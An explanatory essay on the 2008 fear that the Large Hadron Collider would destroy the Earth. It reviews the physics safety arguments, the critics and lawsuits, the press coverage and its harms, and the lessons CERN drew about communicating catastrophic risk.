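# The 2008 fear of the Large Hadron Collider and what it teaches about communicating catastrophic risk

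## What did people fear the collider would do, and why did physicists reject it?

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator in a circular tunnel 27 km around and roughly 100 m underground on the French–Swiss border. It belongs to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund. In 2008, shortly before the machine started, a few critics warned that it might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had already examined the idea and rejected it. The warning still spread worldwide, which makes the episode a useful case for anyone who has to talk in public about a remote chance of catastrophe.

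The LHC sends two beams of protons around the ring in opposite directions, at very nearly the speed of light, and crosses them inside huge detectors. CERN designed it to give each proton an energy of 7 TeV (7 trillion electronvolts, the usual unit for particle energies). A head-on collision then releases 14 TeV, seven times the maximum at the previous record holder, the Tevatron near Chicago. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), known as the LSAG report after CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group, compares this to two mosquitoes bumping into each other. The energy is small by everyday standards, but it is concentrated in an unusually small space. Physicists wanted above all to find the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the origin of mass, and they hoped for hints of dark matter or extra dimensions of space.

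Protons first went all the way round the ring at 10:28 on the morning of 10 September 2008. This "first beam" tested whether the machine could circulate protons. The critics feared collisions at record energy, and none took place that day. According to CERN Courier's *The day the world switched on to particle physics* (2018), the protons had far less energy than those in the Tevatron, which was still running, and CERN had scheduled no collisions for the coming weeks.

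### How a collider could eat a planet

Any mass becomes a black hole if something squeezes it small enough. Under Einstein's general relativity, though, the gravity between two colliding particles is hopelessly weak, and the LHC could not come close to doing the squeezing. The disaster therefore needs several further assumptions, all true at once:

1. Space has extra dimensions, too small or too warped for anyone to have noticed. Gravity leaks into them, so it looks feeble at ordinary distances and becomes strong at tiny ones. Two quarks colliding in the LHC could then form a microscopic black hole.
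2. The black hole does not evaporate. Stephen Hawking argued in 1974 that black holes lose mass by radiating, and that the smallest ones do it fastest. This Hawking radiation should finish off anything the LHC made almost instantly, so the theory has to be wrong.
3. The black hole stays. Protons that meet head-on cancel most of each other's momentum, and a few of the products might move slower than 11 km/s, the speed needed to escape the Earth.
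4. It then grows fast enough to matter.

A black hole made by the collider would be so much smaller than an atom that it would drift through rock as if through empty space, rather than sucking everything in like a vacuum cleaner, as most people imagine. 4 gravitons' physics blog post *LHC Black Hole Reassurance* (2024) describes the simplest estimate, in which the black hole gains mass only when a quark or an electron crosses its horizon. At that rate, it would not even double in size before the stars burn out. This estimate is too simple, because a black hole's gravity also pulls in matter from well outside the horizon. Giddings and Mangano (2008) calculated the effect of this extra matter in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* and found that it makes a large difference in some versions of the extra dimensions.

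The other fear concerned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might pull in ordinary nuclei and grow by converting them into strange matter. Critics had raised this fear in 1999 about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, New York, and by 2008 RHIC's results had made it easier to answer. Particles emerge from its collisions as if from matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees, while a strangelet, like a nucleus, should fall apart at some tens of billions of degrees. Ellis and colleagues compare the odds of producing one to those of making an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot and would have a lower concentration of the protons and neutrons a strangelet needs, so the LHC was less likely to make one than RHIC, which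 had already run for years without incident.

### A safety case that kept moving

Physicists' reasons for not worrying about black holes changed over time, as Johnson (2009) describes in *The Black Hole Case*, a law-review article critical of CERN. In 1999 the panel that reviewed RHIC found the gravitational forces too weak by many orders of magnitude to make a black hole, and dismissed an accelerator that could make one as "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later Steven Giddings, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, published work suggesting that if extra dimensions exist, the LHC might make black holes, perhaps one every second. Two other physicists reached similar results independently. Physicists found this exciting, but it meant they could no longer rely on the 1999 argument.

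CERN's next safety panel, reporting in 2003, accepted the new theory's implication that the LHC would produce black holes. It relied on them evaporating through Hawking radiation, which nobody had ever observed. In 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped establish the effect, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation "remains an open question". Critics seized on the sentence. Unruh told the *New York Times* that they had missed the point, and that physics would "really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate.

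There are good reasons to side with Unruh. Theorists have derived the effect in several ways that avoid the doubtful steps in Hawking's original calculation. Giddings and Mangano also give a more general argument that, in quantum mechanics, everything decays unless a conserved quantity forbids it. A black hole formed from two quarks carries nothing that would stop it from turning back into ordinary particles, and it should do so in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

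That argument is theoretical, however. In 2008 Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who also sat on the LSAG panel, assumed the critics were right that the black holes would be stable, and examined what would follow.

Johnson sees a pattern of retreat, with physicists offering each new argument as confidently as the one it replaced. His complaint is fair about their confidence but weaker about the physics. The 1999 argument failed because theorists had proposed something new about space, and the 2008 argument depends less on trusting theory than the 2003 one did, since it assumes the critics are right about the step they disputed.

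### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei that arrive from space, some with far more energy than any machine can supply. Physicists argued that if collisions at LHC energies were dangerous, cosmic rays would have done the damage long ago.

To compare the two fairly takes a little arithmetic. A cosmic ray strikes a particle that is more or less at rest, so most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy left over for making new particles is about √(2 × E × mc²), where E is the energy of the incoming proton and mc² is the rest energy of the proton it hits, 0.94 × 10⁹ electronvolts. For a cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ electronvolts:

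√(2 × 10¹⁷ × 0.94 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹³ electronvolts, or 14 TeV.

The LHC was designed for collisions of 14 TeV. The most energetic cosmic rays on record reach about 10²⁰ electronvolts, which gives collisions of well over 100 TeV.

Ellis and colleagues estimate that about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with energies above 10¹⁷ electronvolts hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the Earth's whole surface (5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres) and 4.5 billion years, that comes to more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays. Physicists expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its working life. The Earth has therefore already undergone the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes, and the Sun, which has ten thousand times the surface area, about a billion.

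Physicists knew this argument had a gap. The debris of a cosmic-ray collision keeps moving forward, so a black hole from such a collision would travel at almost the speed of light. It might pass through the Earth in a fraction of a second, whereas one from the LHC might stay. The Earth's survival is therefore reassuring only if the Earth would have stopped the cosmic-ray black holes.

The Earth would have stopped electrically charged black holes produced by cosmic rays. Quarks carry charge, so most of these black holes should start out charged, and physicists know very well how charged particles lose energy in matter. Giddings and Mangano estimated that the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV and the Sun would stop much heavier ones, yet both the Earth and the Sun still exist.

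Neutral black holes pose a problem because one might hit only about one particle as it passed through the Earth, and even the Sun would not stop it. They are odd objects to worry about, since they would have to lose their charge without evaporating through Hawking radiation. Both processes rely on much the same quantum physics, and nobody has a consistent theory in which one works and the other fails. Giddings and Mangano allowed for the possibility anyway, and looked for objects denser than the Sun that could stop a neutral black hole.

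The two physicists found their evidence in white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars with roughly the Sun's mass and the Earth's size, and in neutron stars, which are denser still. Cosmic rays hit these stars too, so if collisions at LHC energies can make stable black holes, some would have stopped inside the stars and absorbed the dense matter quickly. Wherever a number was uncertain, the physicists chose the value least favorable to their argument, assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star. The answer depends on how many dimensions there are, counting time as one (our familiar world has four).

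| Dimensions | Shortest time to threaten the Earth | How long a dense star would survive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (most dangerous version) | about 300,000 years | white dwarf: a few thousand years |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | white dwarf: a few thousand years |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | white dwarf: up to 80 million years |
| 8 or more | around 100 billion years | neutron star: about 10 million years |

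The Sun has about five billion years left, so with seven or more dimensions the case for the Earth's safety needs no evidence from other stars. With five or six, Giddings and Mangano say the times a black hole would take to consume the Earth are "too short to provide comfortable constraints", so the argument rests on white dwarfs. Some white dwarfs are unsuitable because a strong magnetic field reduces the energy of incoming cosmic rays, but Johnson counts eight in the paper with the right mass, a weak enough field and a sufficient age. They are between roughly 100 million and 2.5 billion years old, whereas on the disaster hypothesis they should have lasted a few thousand years.

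Neutron stars have far stronger magnetic fields, so the evidence from them is indirect. Many have a companion star. A cosmic ray that strikes the companion could make a neutral black hole, which would pass through the magnetic field undeflected and enter the neutron star. This evidence depends more on what cosmic rays are made of, and it serves mostly as backup.

A five-member panel that included the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft endorsed the LSAG safety report, according to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. The panel was reviewing the report for CERN's own governing council, and the report was written mostly by CERN staff. Physicists elsewhere have found its method good enough to reuse. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) applied it to a proposed 100 TeV collider in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*.

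### The critics and their lawsuits

Very few people pressed the case against the LHC, and none was a working particle physicist. Walter Wagner, whom Physics World describes as a trained nuclear physicist, had also led the complaints about RHIC. Luis Sancho, who sued alongside Wagner, claimed to be a leading researcher in "Time Theory". Otto Rössler of the University of Tübingen had an established reputation as a pioneer of chaos theory, and calculated that the world might end a little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. CERN arranged for Hermann Nicolai, of a Max Planck institute for gravitational physics, to examine Rössler's argument. Nicolai found it invalid and internally inconsistent, and two journals rejected Rössler's work.

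The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga was the most serious of the critics. In a paper posted in August 2008, Plaga praised Giddings and Mangano's work but argued that it left "a residual catastrophic risk". Plaga based one argument on a different model of microscopic black holes, from the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which a black hole might grow fast and release energy equal to 12 megatons of TNT every second. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days that Plaga had applied a formula inconsistently. A few months later, Casadio and Harms, with Sergio Fabi, argued from their own model that the LHC posed no such danger.

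Plaga also argued that Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes above a certain minimum size, and that smaller ones might pass through white dwarfs. They did not mention this argument in their reply, and Johnson is right to call that a gap. The gap is narrow because those smaller black holes would still have to be stable and neutral, contrary to everything physicists expect of them.

The courts never ruled on the physics. Wagner and Sancho sued in Hawaii in March 2008, without a lawyer, asking for an environmental impact statement from the US government, which had helped to pay for the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September because the US share of the funding was too small to give the court jurisdiction under the environmental law they had invoked, though she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". In Europe, opponents asked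 the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order to prevent the start-up. The court refused on 29 August 2008, in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

### Collisions at last

An electrical fault wrecked about 400 m of the machine nine days after the first beam, and repairs took 14 months. The first collisions came in November 2009. According to CERN Courier, the LHC reached 7 TeV in March 2010, led to the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 and reached 13 TeV in 2015.

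John Ellis, the CERN theorist on the LSAG panel, had told colleagues in August 2008 that the way to end the argument was to get the LHC working, and that within weeks they would know the panel was right. Johnson objects, correctly, that a safe start could not show this, because in the scenarios that Giddings and Mangano took seriously a black hole would grow unnoticed for thousands of years. The years of running do count against the fast scenarios, since Plaga's explosion has not happened and Rössler's five years, counted from 2015, ended around 2020. The best evidence against the slow ones is still the survival of a few old white dwarfs. All the scenarios also assume that the LHC can make black holes, which would require extra dimensions. By 2018 it had found no conclusive sign of these or of any other physics beyond the standard theory.

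## What happened in September 2008, and how well is the harm documented?

No collisions were planned for 10 September 2008, so the Earth was in no danger that day even if the critics were right about the physics. But newspapers and television channels had announced that the world might end that day, and most of the harm that people now associate with the episode happened within about a week of it. Some of that harm is well documented, but the evidence for the rest is either one person's remark or numbers that grew as people retold them.

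### The countdown in the press

British tabloids ran alarming headlines in the days before the LHC was switched on. Physics World's *LHC fever hits the UK* quoted one from the Sun, "End of the world due in nine days". Astroengine (2008), a space blog, expressed dismay that the Daily Mail had asked "Are we all going to die next Wednesday?" The Mail's answer was no, but only near the end of the article did its writer admit that CERN's scientists did not take the threat seriously and explain that cosmic rays would have done the damage long ago. Readers who got that far had little reason to fear, but many people see only the headline. The Sun was openly joking. In *Angels & Demons, Tom Hanks and Peter Higgs*, James Gillies (2024), CERN's head of communications at the time, recalled that the paper reminded readers to cancel their subscriptions before the switch-on.

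Broadcasters preferred to compare the LHC to the Big Bang. The BBC called the switch-on "Big Bang Day", and its speech station Radio 4 spent the whole day on it, with a studio just off the CERN control centre. Shobhit Mahajan, a physicist at the University of Delhi, complained in Down To Earth's *A momentous bang* that the comparison was bogus, because the LHC's energies were about a million billion times lower than those of the Big Bang. The name stuck anyway, and "Big Bang machine" sounds much more dangerous than "proton accelerator".

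Roger Highfield, then science editor of the Telegraph, told CERN Courier ten years later that the doomsayers' "potty claim" about a black hole had taken the story "to a whole new level" and put it on front pages. Ian Sample, science editor of the Guardian, arrived at CERN that morning expecting protesters chained to the fence but found none. Inside, a television host was recording a piece about how the world might end when the machine came on. Sample called it "shameful" and a circus that the media had done much to create.

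The scare probably enlarged the audience more than it created it. *CERN* (Chalmers, 2009), a Physics World interview with Gillies, reports that media visits to the laboratory had already tripled, from about 200 a year before 2004 to 600 in 2007. The reporters who spoke to CERN Courier also mentioned the hunt for the Higgs boson, the look of the giant detectors, and the local story that nearly every country had in its own people working on the machine. Gillies told Chalmers that the frenzy had "ultimately" helped CERN by generating interest. John Ellis, a CERN theorist, went further in a 2010 talk, saying he suspected that many viewers had only wanted to see whether "we would be blown to smithereens" (Dacey, 2010, *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth*). These are all impressions, and nobody seems to have asked the viewers why they watched.

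### A billion viewers, more or less

The usual claim that a billion people watched the event goes back to Eurovision, which sent the live pictures to television networks. CERN paid about 50,000 Swiss francs for the service. Twelve days after the event, Gillies (2008), in *LHC First Beam media work*, gave colleagues Eurovision's figures of 450 broadcasters, 2,500 transmissions and an "audience in hundreds of millions". By January 2009, Gillies was telling Chalmers that Eurovision estimated "exposure to 1bn people".

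"Exposure" can include everyone who might have seen a clip, whether or not they did. The introduction to the same interview nevertheless said that an estimated billion people had watched. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SBU Professor, Historian, Puts “Doomsday” Scenarios in Perspective* put the figure at more than a billion, and by 2010 Ellis was speaking of "the billions who tuned in". None of these accounts explains how its figure was calculated. "Hundreds of millions" is the safer estimate, but it also lacks a stated method. The count of 2,500 transmissions is probably more reliable, since a distributor can log those.

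Counts of press articles and journalists also vary. CERN Courier counts some 6,000 press articles on the day, and Brookhaven more than 4,000. Gillies's slides from that month give 300 journalists and support staff at CERN, the 2009 interview gives 340 journalists, and Gillies's 2024 memoir gives "around 1000 media professionals". By any of these counts the event was enormous for a machine test, but the earliest figures deserve the most trust.

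### The death threats

The reports of death threats began with Brian Cox, a University of Manchester physicist who worked on one of the LHC's experiments and helped to present the BBC's coverage. On 5 September, Highfield (2008), in *Scientists get death threats over Large Hadron Collider*, cited Cox as saying that Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had received threats. TechRadar's *Scientists get death threats from idiots over possible apocalypse* repeated this and credited the Telegraph. The New York Sun's *Scientists Get Death Threats Over Big Bang Experiment* also cited Cox, but said more broadly that "members of the team" had received threats. The day before the start-up, Scientific American's *LHC to switch on early tomorrow amid death threats* mentioned the threats without naming a source. Three of the four stories therefore relied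 on Cox, although a reader who saw them all might have thought that each newsroom had confirmed the threats itself.

The threats to Wilczek have separate support. In Computerworld's *MIT physicist gets death threat over collider experiment*, an MIT spokeswoman said that the campus and Cambridge police knew about them. Wilczek was an odd target because he no longer had any connection with the LHC, though he had spent six years on a scientific advisory committee for it. Computerworld also noted that he had taken the US government's side in Wagner and Sancho's lawsuit, which may be how angry people learned his name.

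The evidence of harm to anyone else is thin. Gillies told Highfield in 2008 about callers and e-mailers, some in tears and some hostile. One kind of message read "You are evil and dangerous and you are going to destroy the world", which is abusive but not a death threat. In the 2009 interview, Gillies described worried callers who demanded to know whom CERN answered to, and mentioned "heightened security on the day", but did not mention death threats. In the 2024 memoir, Gillies lists death threats alongside lawsuits and calls to shut CERN down, but does not say who received them. Gillies also repeats reports that schools closed on start-up day so that children could be with their parents, but does not name a school.

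There appears to be no record of any arrest or charge over the threats, or of any physical attack on CERN or its staff. However, Physics Today's *Hackers attack Large Hadron Collider* (2008) relays a Telegraph story that a group calling itself the Greek Security Team broke into a CERN website while the first protons were circulating and put up its own page. The words the Telegraph quoted, "We are 2600 - dont mess with us", are a boast with no obvious link to black holes.

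So the claim that scientists received death threats is true of one named person, whose university confirmed that the police knew. It may well be true of others, but the only evidence for that is what Cox and Gillies said.

Cox added to the week's ill feeling by saying "Anyone who thinks the LHC will destroy the world is a twat", which was quoted around the world. Some people doubted that he had said it, including a reader of the science fiction site Futurismic, who insisted that Cox "didn't actually say that". Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, traced the line to an interview in the Radio Times, the BBC's listings magazine, which had replaced the middle of the last word with asterisks. The magazine had asked about concerns that the LHC could destroy the Earth, and Cox's answer also blamed "a small group of nutters". Astroengine's *A Statement By Professor Brian Cox*, which introduced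 a follow-up from Cox, also treated the quotation as genuine.

Cox almost certainly did say it, but the context changed as it was repeated. Highfield's article linked the line to the news about Wilczek with the word "adding", so it read as anger at people who were threatening a colleague. In the Radio Times, it applied to anyone who believed the doomsday claim. The Practical Ethics post objected that readers would apply it to even more people, including several Oxford academics who thought even a very slim chance of destroying the Earth deserved serious thought.

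### India

Indian television treated the subject with much less irony. Herman reported in *World Does Not End; Indian TV Warned About Panicking Viewers*, for Voice of America, that the Hindi news channels India TV and Aaj Tak repeatedly showed dramatic scenes of the end of the world in the days before the start-up. Herman also reported that the first collisions were due on 21 October, so the channels had the wrong date even by the critics' reckoning. A Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn described thousands of people in east India going to temples to pray and fast, while others ate their favourite foods in case it was their last chance. My Right Word (2008), a blog and so a weaker source, quotes a more exact figure from an unnamed press report, which said one temple in Orissa had 1,000 extra worshippers on the day before the first beam.

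The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting sent both channels an advisory that week. Newswatch's *I&B ministry pulls up 2 Hindi channels for spreading panic* (2008) quotes the ministry's complaint that they had spread "misinformation, fear and horror". The ministry relied on two of India's cable television rules, sub-rule 6(1)(o) on programmes unsuitable for unrestricted public exhibition and sub-rule 6(5) on programmes unsuitable for children. Neither required the ministry to show that the black hole story was false. In Rediff's *Show restraint in 'Big Bang' coverage, channels told* (2008), an official told the Press Trust of India that the ministry normally waits for viewers to complain but had acted on its own this time, and that the advisory was a first warning.

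The ministry could have gone further. Newswatch explains that the ministry can send a channel a formal notice to justify itself, after which a committee drawn from several ministries decides on a penalty, ranging from an on-screen apology to a ban. Only a year earlier, the government had temporarily taken Fashion TV and AXN off the air for "indecent content".

Poonam Saxena, a media critic at the Hindustan Times, thought channels should regulate themselves, with no role for the government. There is a good reason for this view, since a ministry that can punish a false alarm can also punish a true one that embarrasses it. But Saxena also told Herman that "cut-throat competition" for ratings had driven many Hindi news channels towards tabloid coverage. A channel that regulated itself would therefore lose viewers to its rivals. The ministry also wrote to two broadcasters' associations, asking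 them to advise their members to avoid such stories. One of them, the Indian Broadcasting Foundation, forwarded the request to all the news channels, but its secretary-general would not say where the government should draw the line.

On the day of the first beam, a 16-year-old girl in the state of Madhya Pradesh died by suicide. Police confirmed the death to Reuters, and her father attributed it to distress over doomsday predictions on the news. He said she had asked him and other relatives over the previous two days about the world ending on 10 September, and that they had told her not to worry and tried to distract her.

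Reports differ on the details, including how the girl died. The Press Trust of India, citing other media, placed the family in Sarangpur, in Rajgarh district, and said that she had seen the predictions on a neighbour's television. Reuters named only the state. None of the reports mentions an inquest, and no later inquiry appears to have tested the father's account. Some retellings still used firmer wording. The Press Trust of India wrote that the coverage had "allegedly" led to the death, whereas Mahajan wrote in Down To Earth that the scare had resulted in "at least one" suicide, though no second case has come to light.

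The World Health Organization's guidance for the media, which it updated in 2023, asks journalists not to reduce a suicide to a single factor. Several things usually act together, such as mental illness, conflict, loss or isolation, and the event that a grieving family remembers best may be only the most recent. A simple explanation can also harm readers who are themselves at risk, because it presents suicide as an understandable response to one event. The father's account deserves respect, and the broadcasts may well have added to his daughter's distress. The evidence does not support the claim that the LHC scare, on its own, killed her. (The same guidance asks for a pointer to help. In India the government's Tele-MANAS line answers on 14416, and most countries have a similar service.)

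### How many people were afraid?

Some people were terrified. Callers begged Gillies to tell them their children were safe. An anonymous commenter on Astroengine wrote that the worry had made them ill and that a NASA scientist's opinion had calmed them. According to the New York Sun, some people expected earthquakes and tsunamis, which suggests that they had heard the warnings but not the reasoning behind them. These calls and comments cannot show how common the fear was, because people who were not worried had little reason to call or comment.

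The best evidence comes from New Zealand, where the polling company UMR questioned 750 adults before the accident of 19 September. Three conflicting summaries of the poll survive. NZ Herald reported that 53% had followed the story moderately to very closely, and that 27% of that group were moderately to very concerned about a black hole ending the world, or about 14% of the whole sample (0.53 × 0.27). Curia's *Hadron Collider* (2008), a post on another pollster's blog, gives the 27% as a share of everyone surveyed and adds that 8% were very concerned. Science Media Centre's *Kiwis surveyed on the Large Hadron Collider* gives the 27% as a share of those following the story, as the Herald does, but also says that 10% of everyone surveyed were concerned, which fits neither of the other summaries.

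The Herald also quoted UMR's director, so its account may be the closest to the original. The director said the poll showed that "thousands" of New Zealanders were worried, which was an understatement, since even 10% of the country's roughly three million adults would be about 300,000 people. But "moderately concerned" is a mild answer to a question that mentions the end of the world, and many who gave it may have thought the danger very unlikely. The stated margin of error of 3.6 percentage points applies to the full sample, and would be nearer five points for the 400 or so people who had followed the story.

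Online polls at the time produced a similar number, but they are very weak evidence of what the public thought. The Guardian asked readers whether they were worried that the machine would "unwittingly destroy the planet" or thought this "scientifically illiterate, millenarian twaddle", in the wording preserved by File 770, a science fiction news site. Morgan, in *A Nation of Doomsayers*, found that between 25% and 30% of the votes went to the black hole option. Respondents had chosen to take part, some were surely joking, and the question didn't allow for the view that the risk was small but real. More votes would not have helped, because even a very large self-selected poll reveals nothing about the people who don't answer.

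India, where the fear seems to have been most intense, has no comparable poll, only the reports of crowded temples. The evidence for Britain and the United States is headlines and anecdotes. Judging by the New Zealand figures, a substantial minority of people probably felt some worry and a much smaller number felt real dread, but this is a guess based on one small country.

The sociologist Robert Bartholomew, quoted in The Society Pages (2008) that autumn, called the fear "a social delusion with legs". He predicted that the number of believers would grow in the short term and that fears would return when collisions began. A reader objected that this made the fear sound spontaneous, which is a good objection given how much the newspapers and channels had done to spread it. Bartholomew's prediction does not seem to have come true. By Gillies's account, the black hole story gave way to excitement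 about the Higgs boson once the LHC was running in earnest in 2010 and no disaster had followed.

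## How did CERN talk about the risk, and was it right to say zero?

The callers who begged James Gillies to say that their children were safe wanted a yes or a no. More than a year earlier, CERN had decided to say there was no risk and not to talk about small probabilities, because of what had happened to Brookhaven in 1999.

### "Not plausible"

In March 1999 Scientific American ran "A Little Big Bang", an article about RHIC, a collider that Brookhaven was about to start. Worried readers "inundated" the magazine with mail, according to Wong's *The Safety of Strangelets*. The magazine printed two of the letters in July, and Kapusta (2008) quotes from both in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*. Michael Cogill of British Columbia feared that physicists might "somehow alter the underlying nature of things". Walter Wagner, who later sued over the LHC, had calculated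 that RHIC was too weak to make a black hole, but he added that "my calculations might be wrong" and asked whether the machine was "for certain below the threshold".

Frank Wilczek wrote the magazine's reply. He called black holes at RHIC "incredible", but then raised a danger that neither letter had mentioned, the "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would make strangelets. He compared the feared result to ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches, and judged such a disaster "not plausible". To a physicist, both phrases mean no. A worried reader could easily think "not plausible" was the weaker of the two, and might also notice that an eminent physicist had raised the new danger himself.

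On 18 July the Sunday Times published "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Kapusta, a nuclear theorist, thought the article calmer than its headline. It closed with John Nelson, a physicist at Birmingham, calling any risk "astonishingly unlikely" but adding "I could not prove it". (Kapusta told this story in 2005 to a boatload of physicists on the Danube, and a voice from near the bow shouted that he was John Nelson and that the paper had misquoted him.)

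The next day Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, announced that "responsible scientists" had examined the matter and found "no chance" of disaster, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999). But the Sunday Times had just reported that the laboratory was setting up a committee to investigate the same question, and the committee did not finish until late September. The Sunday Times reporter said that Brookhaven had "mishandled" its response. A columnist for LA Weekly asked the laboratory for reassurance, received an e-mail saying "We certainly do not wish to destroy the Earth", and found the reply "disquieting". Physics Today's *Experts dismiss doomsday scenarios for RHIC* reported that the four-man committee, which included Wilczek, eventually declared the disasters "firmly excluded".

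CERN concluded that Wilczek had said too much. Jos Engelen, its chief scientific officer, told Elizabeth Kolbert for a *New Yorker* article in May 2007 that Wilczek was far cleverer than he was but "perhaps a bit naïve". CERN now instructed its officials to say not that "the probability is very small but that the probability is zero". Devine (2007), a blog post by Wilczek's wife, quotes this passage and disputes its premise. She says Wilczek wrote a long, careful reply and somebody at Scientific American cut it to its most dramatic part. If so, the public never saw the careful explanation, and 1999 is poor evidence that such explanations frighten people. It is also poor evidence that flat denial works, because Brookhaven had tried that without much success.

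CERN's documents did become more absolute over the following year. Johnson compares three of them from 2008. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. The LSAG report, which relied on their work, found "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which reviewed both, called the case a "proof" that excluded "any possibility" of harm. The evidence was the same each time. The stronger wording fits Engelen's instruction, but committees often drop qualifications when they summarize, and Johnson does not show that anyone ordered the change.

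Physicists elsewhere were under no such instruction. In March 2008 Nima Arkani-Hamed, a theorist in Princeton, told the *New York Times* that the doomsday worries had no merit, but that in quantum physics almost anything has some probability. He said the LHC might even make "dragons that might eat us up" (quoted in jdrouin, 2008, *Apocalypse by Particle Accelerator*). He was joking about how little such probabilities mean, but the remark appeared in a news story about a lawsuit over those fears. Certainty did not satisfy everyone either. That July, the Washington Times (2008) mocked CERN's scientists both for saying "no conceivable danger" and for using words like "unlikely".

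### Jokes about antimatter, little about black holes

CERN handled two doomsday stories very differently. One came from *Angels & Demons*, Dan Brown's 2000 novel, in which thieves steal a quarter of a gram of antimatter from CERN to blow up the Vatican. The novel sold slowly until Brown's later book, *The Da Vinci Code*, became a blockbuster. Gillies (2013) writes in *Angels, Demons and Black Holes* that CERN considered ignoring the novel, fighting it, or treating it as an opportunity.

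CERN treated Dan Brown's novel *Angels & Demons* as an opportunity. In 2005 its website's home page showed a picture of the top-secret space plane that the novel gives CERN's director-general. Anyone who clicked on it learned that CERN had no space plane but did make antimatter, about a billionth of a gram a year. At that rate, the novel's thieves would have had to wait 250 million years for the amount they stole. Gillies recalls that traffic to the site rose tenfold almost overnight.

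CERN at first kept a low profile about black holes. It later held public discussions at its open days, and rebutting the story became "almost a full-time job" for the press office. In January 2009 Gillies told Chalmers that CERN had not wanted to engage with "scaremongers" and had not expected the story to go so far. With hindsight, he would have treated it exactly like *Angels & Demons*, by putting up a web page early and having some fun with it. He also wished that other physicists had spoken up sooner, because "we needed other voices" besides CERN's own.

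In his 2013 slides, Gillies wrote of the two stories that "we'd have treated them much the same way". The slide sets "CERN in fiction" beside "CERN in fiction dressed up as fact", so he more likely meant that both stories deserved the same treatment than that he was content with what CERN had done. The first reading repeats his regret of 2009.

He was right about starting early and using outside voices, but his point about fun is more doubtful. Nobody was frightened enough by the space plane to phone CERN in tears. A joke works well on people who already suspect an idea is silly, but a frightened person may take it as a sign that nobody is listening.

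CERN's best decision was to let reporters watch the start-up. Engineers prefer to start a new accelerator in private, because it may well not work. But in 2008 news organizations were telling CERN that they would come whether or not they were invited. Gillies told Robert Aymar, the director-general, that CERN could either let the reporters in or have them stand outside and report that it was starting "the doomsday machine in secrecy behind the fence". Aymar let them in. CERN had not rehearsed the start-up, and the reporters watched as a cooling fault delayed it that morning. Gillies believed that they appreciated seeing something real.

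CERN became less open after the breakdown of 19 September, when a faulty connection between magnets caused an electrical arc and escaping helium knocked several magnets off their stands. CERN announced the fault the next day and said on 23 September that the machine would not restart until 2009, but it published no analysis until 16 October. Meanwhile, somebody removed an entry from the LHC's logbook, and CERN put passwords on photographs and slides that had appeared on blogs. Gillies told Chalmers that the logbook edit was a naive mistake and that Aymar had wanted staff to hear the news from him first. But he admitted that CERN had "probably tried too hard to keep tight control", and that saying a little more would have stopped many of the rumours.

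In 2013 Gillies gave CERN's handling of the breakdown a tentative six out of ten. In 2024 he said its honesty and openness had "paid dividends". The earlier accounts are more convincing because he gave them closer to the event and they were less flattering to him. The difference matters because an organization that says "zero" is asking people to take its word, and they are less likely to if it seems to be hiding something.

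### The case against zero

Some of the sharpest criticism of the official reassurance came from physicists who did not expect a disaster. One was Francesco Calogero, a theorist in Rome who had accepted the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the Pugwash disarmament conferences. In *Might a laboratory experiment now being planned destroy planet Earth* (Calogero, 2001), he found the RHIC safety papers occasionally "biased towards allaying fears". He understood the motive, since needless fear could block a good experiment, but he thought many colleagues cared more about public relations than about objectivity. He proposed appointing a blue team to assess the danger as objectively as it could and a red team to make a genuine effort to prove the experiment dangerous.

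CERN never set up a red team for the LHC. Giddings and Mangano did part of what one would have done when they assumed that black holes would not evaporate, though they believed they would. But Mangano worked for CERN, and Johnson argues that almost every qualified expert has a stake in the answer. Physicists remembered that the US Congress had cancelled a bigger collider in Texas in 1993. Mangano told an Oxford conference in 2008 that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place".

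Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, makes a similar complaint about US agencies. Regulators often step in when a private company's activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, yet the Department of Energy could decide whether its own collider was safe enough. Johnson wants courts to be able to intervene. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) examines this proposal.

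Physicists live on the Earth too, which is a good answer to anyone who accuses them of recklessness, but it does not rule out bias. People who are sure that something is safe may check a reassuring result less carefully than an alarming one, and something like this seems to have happened with RHIC.

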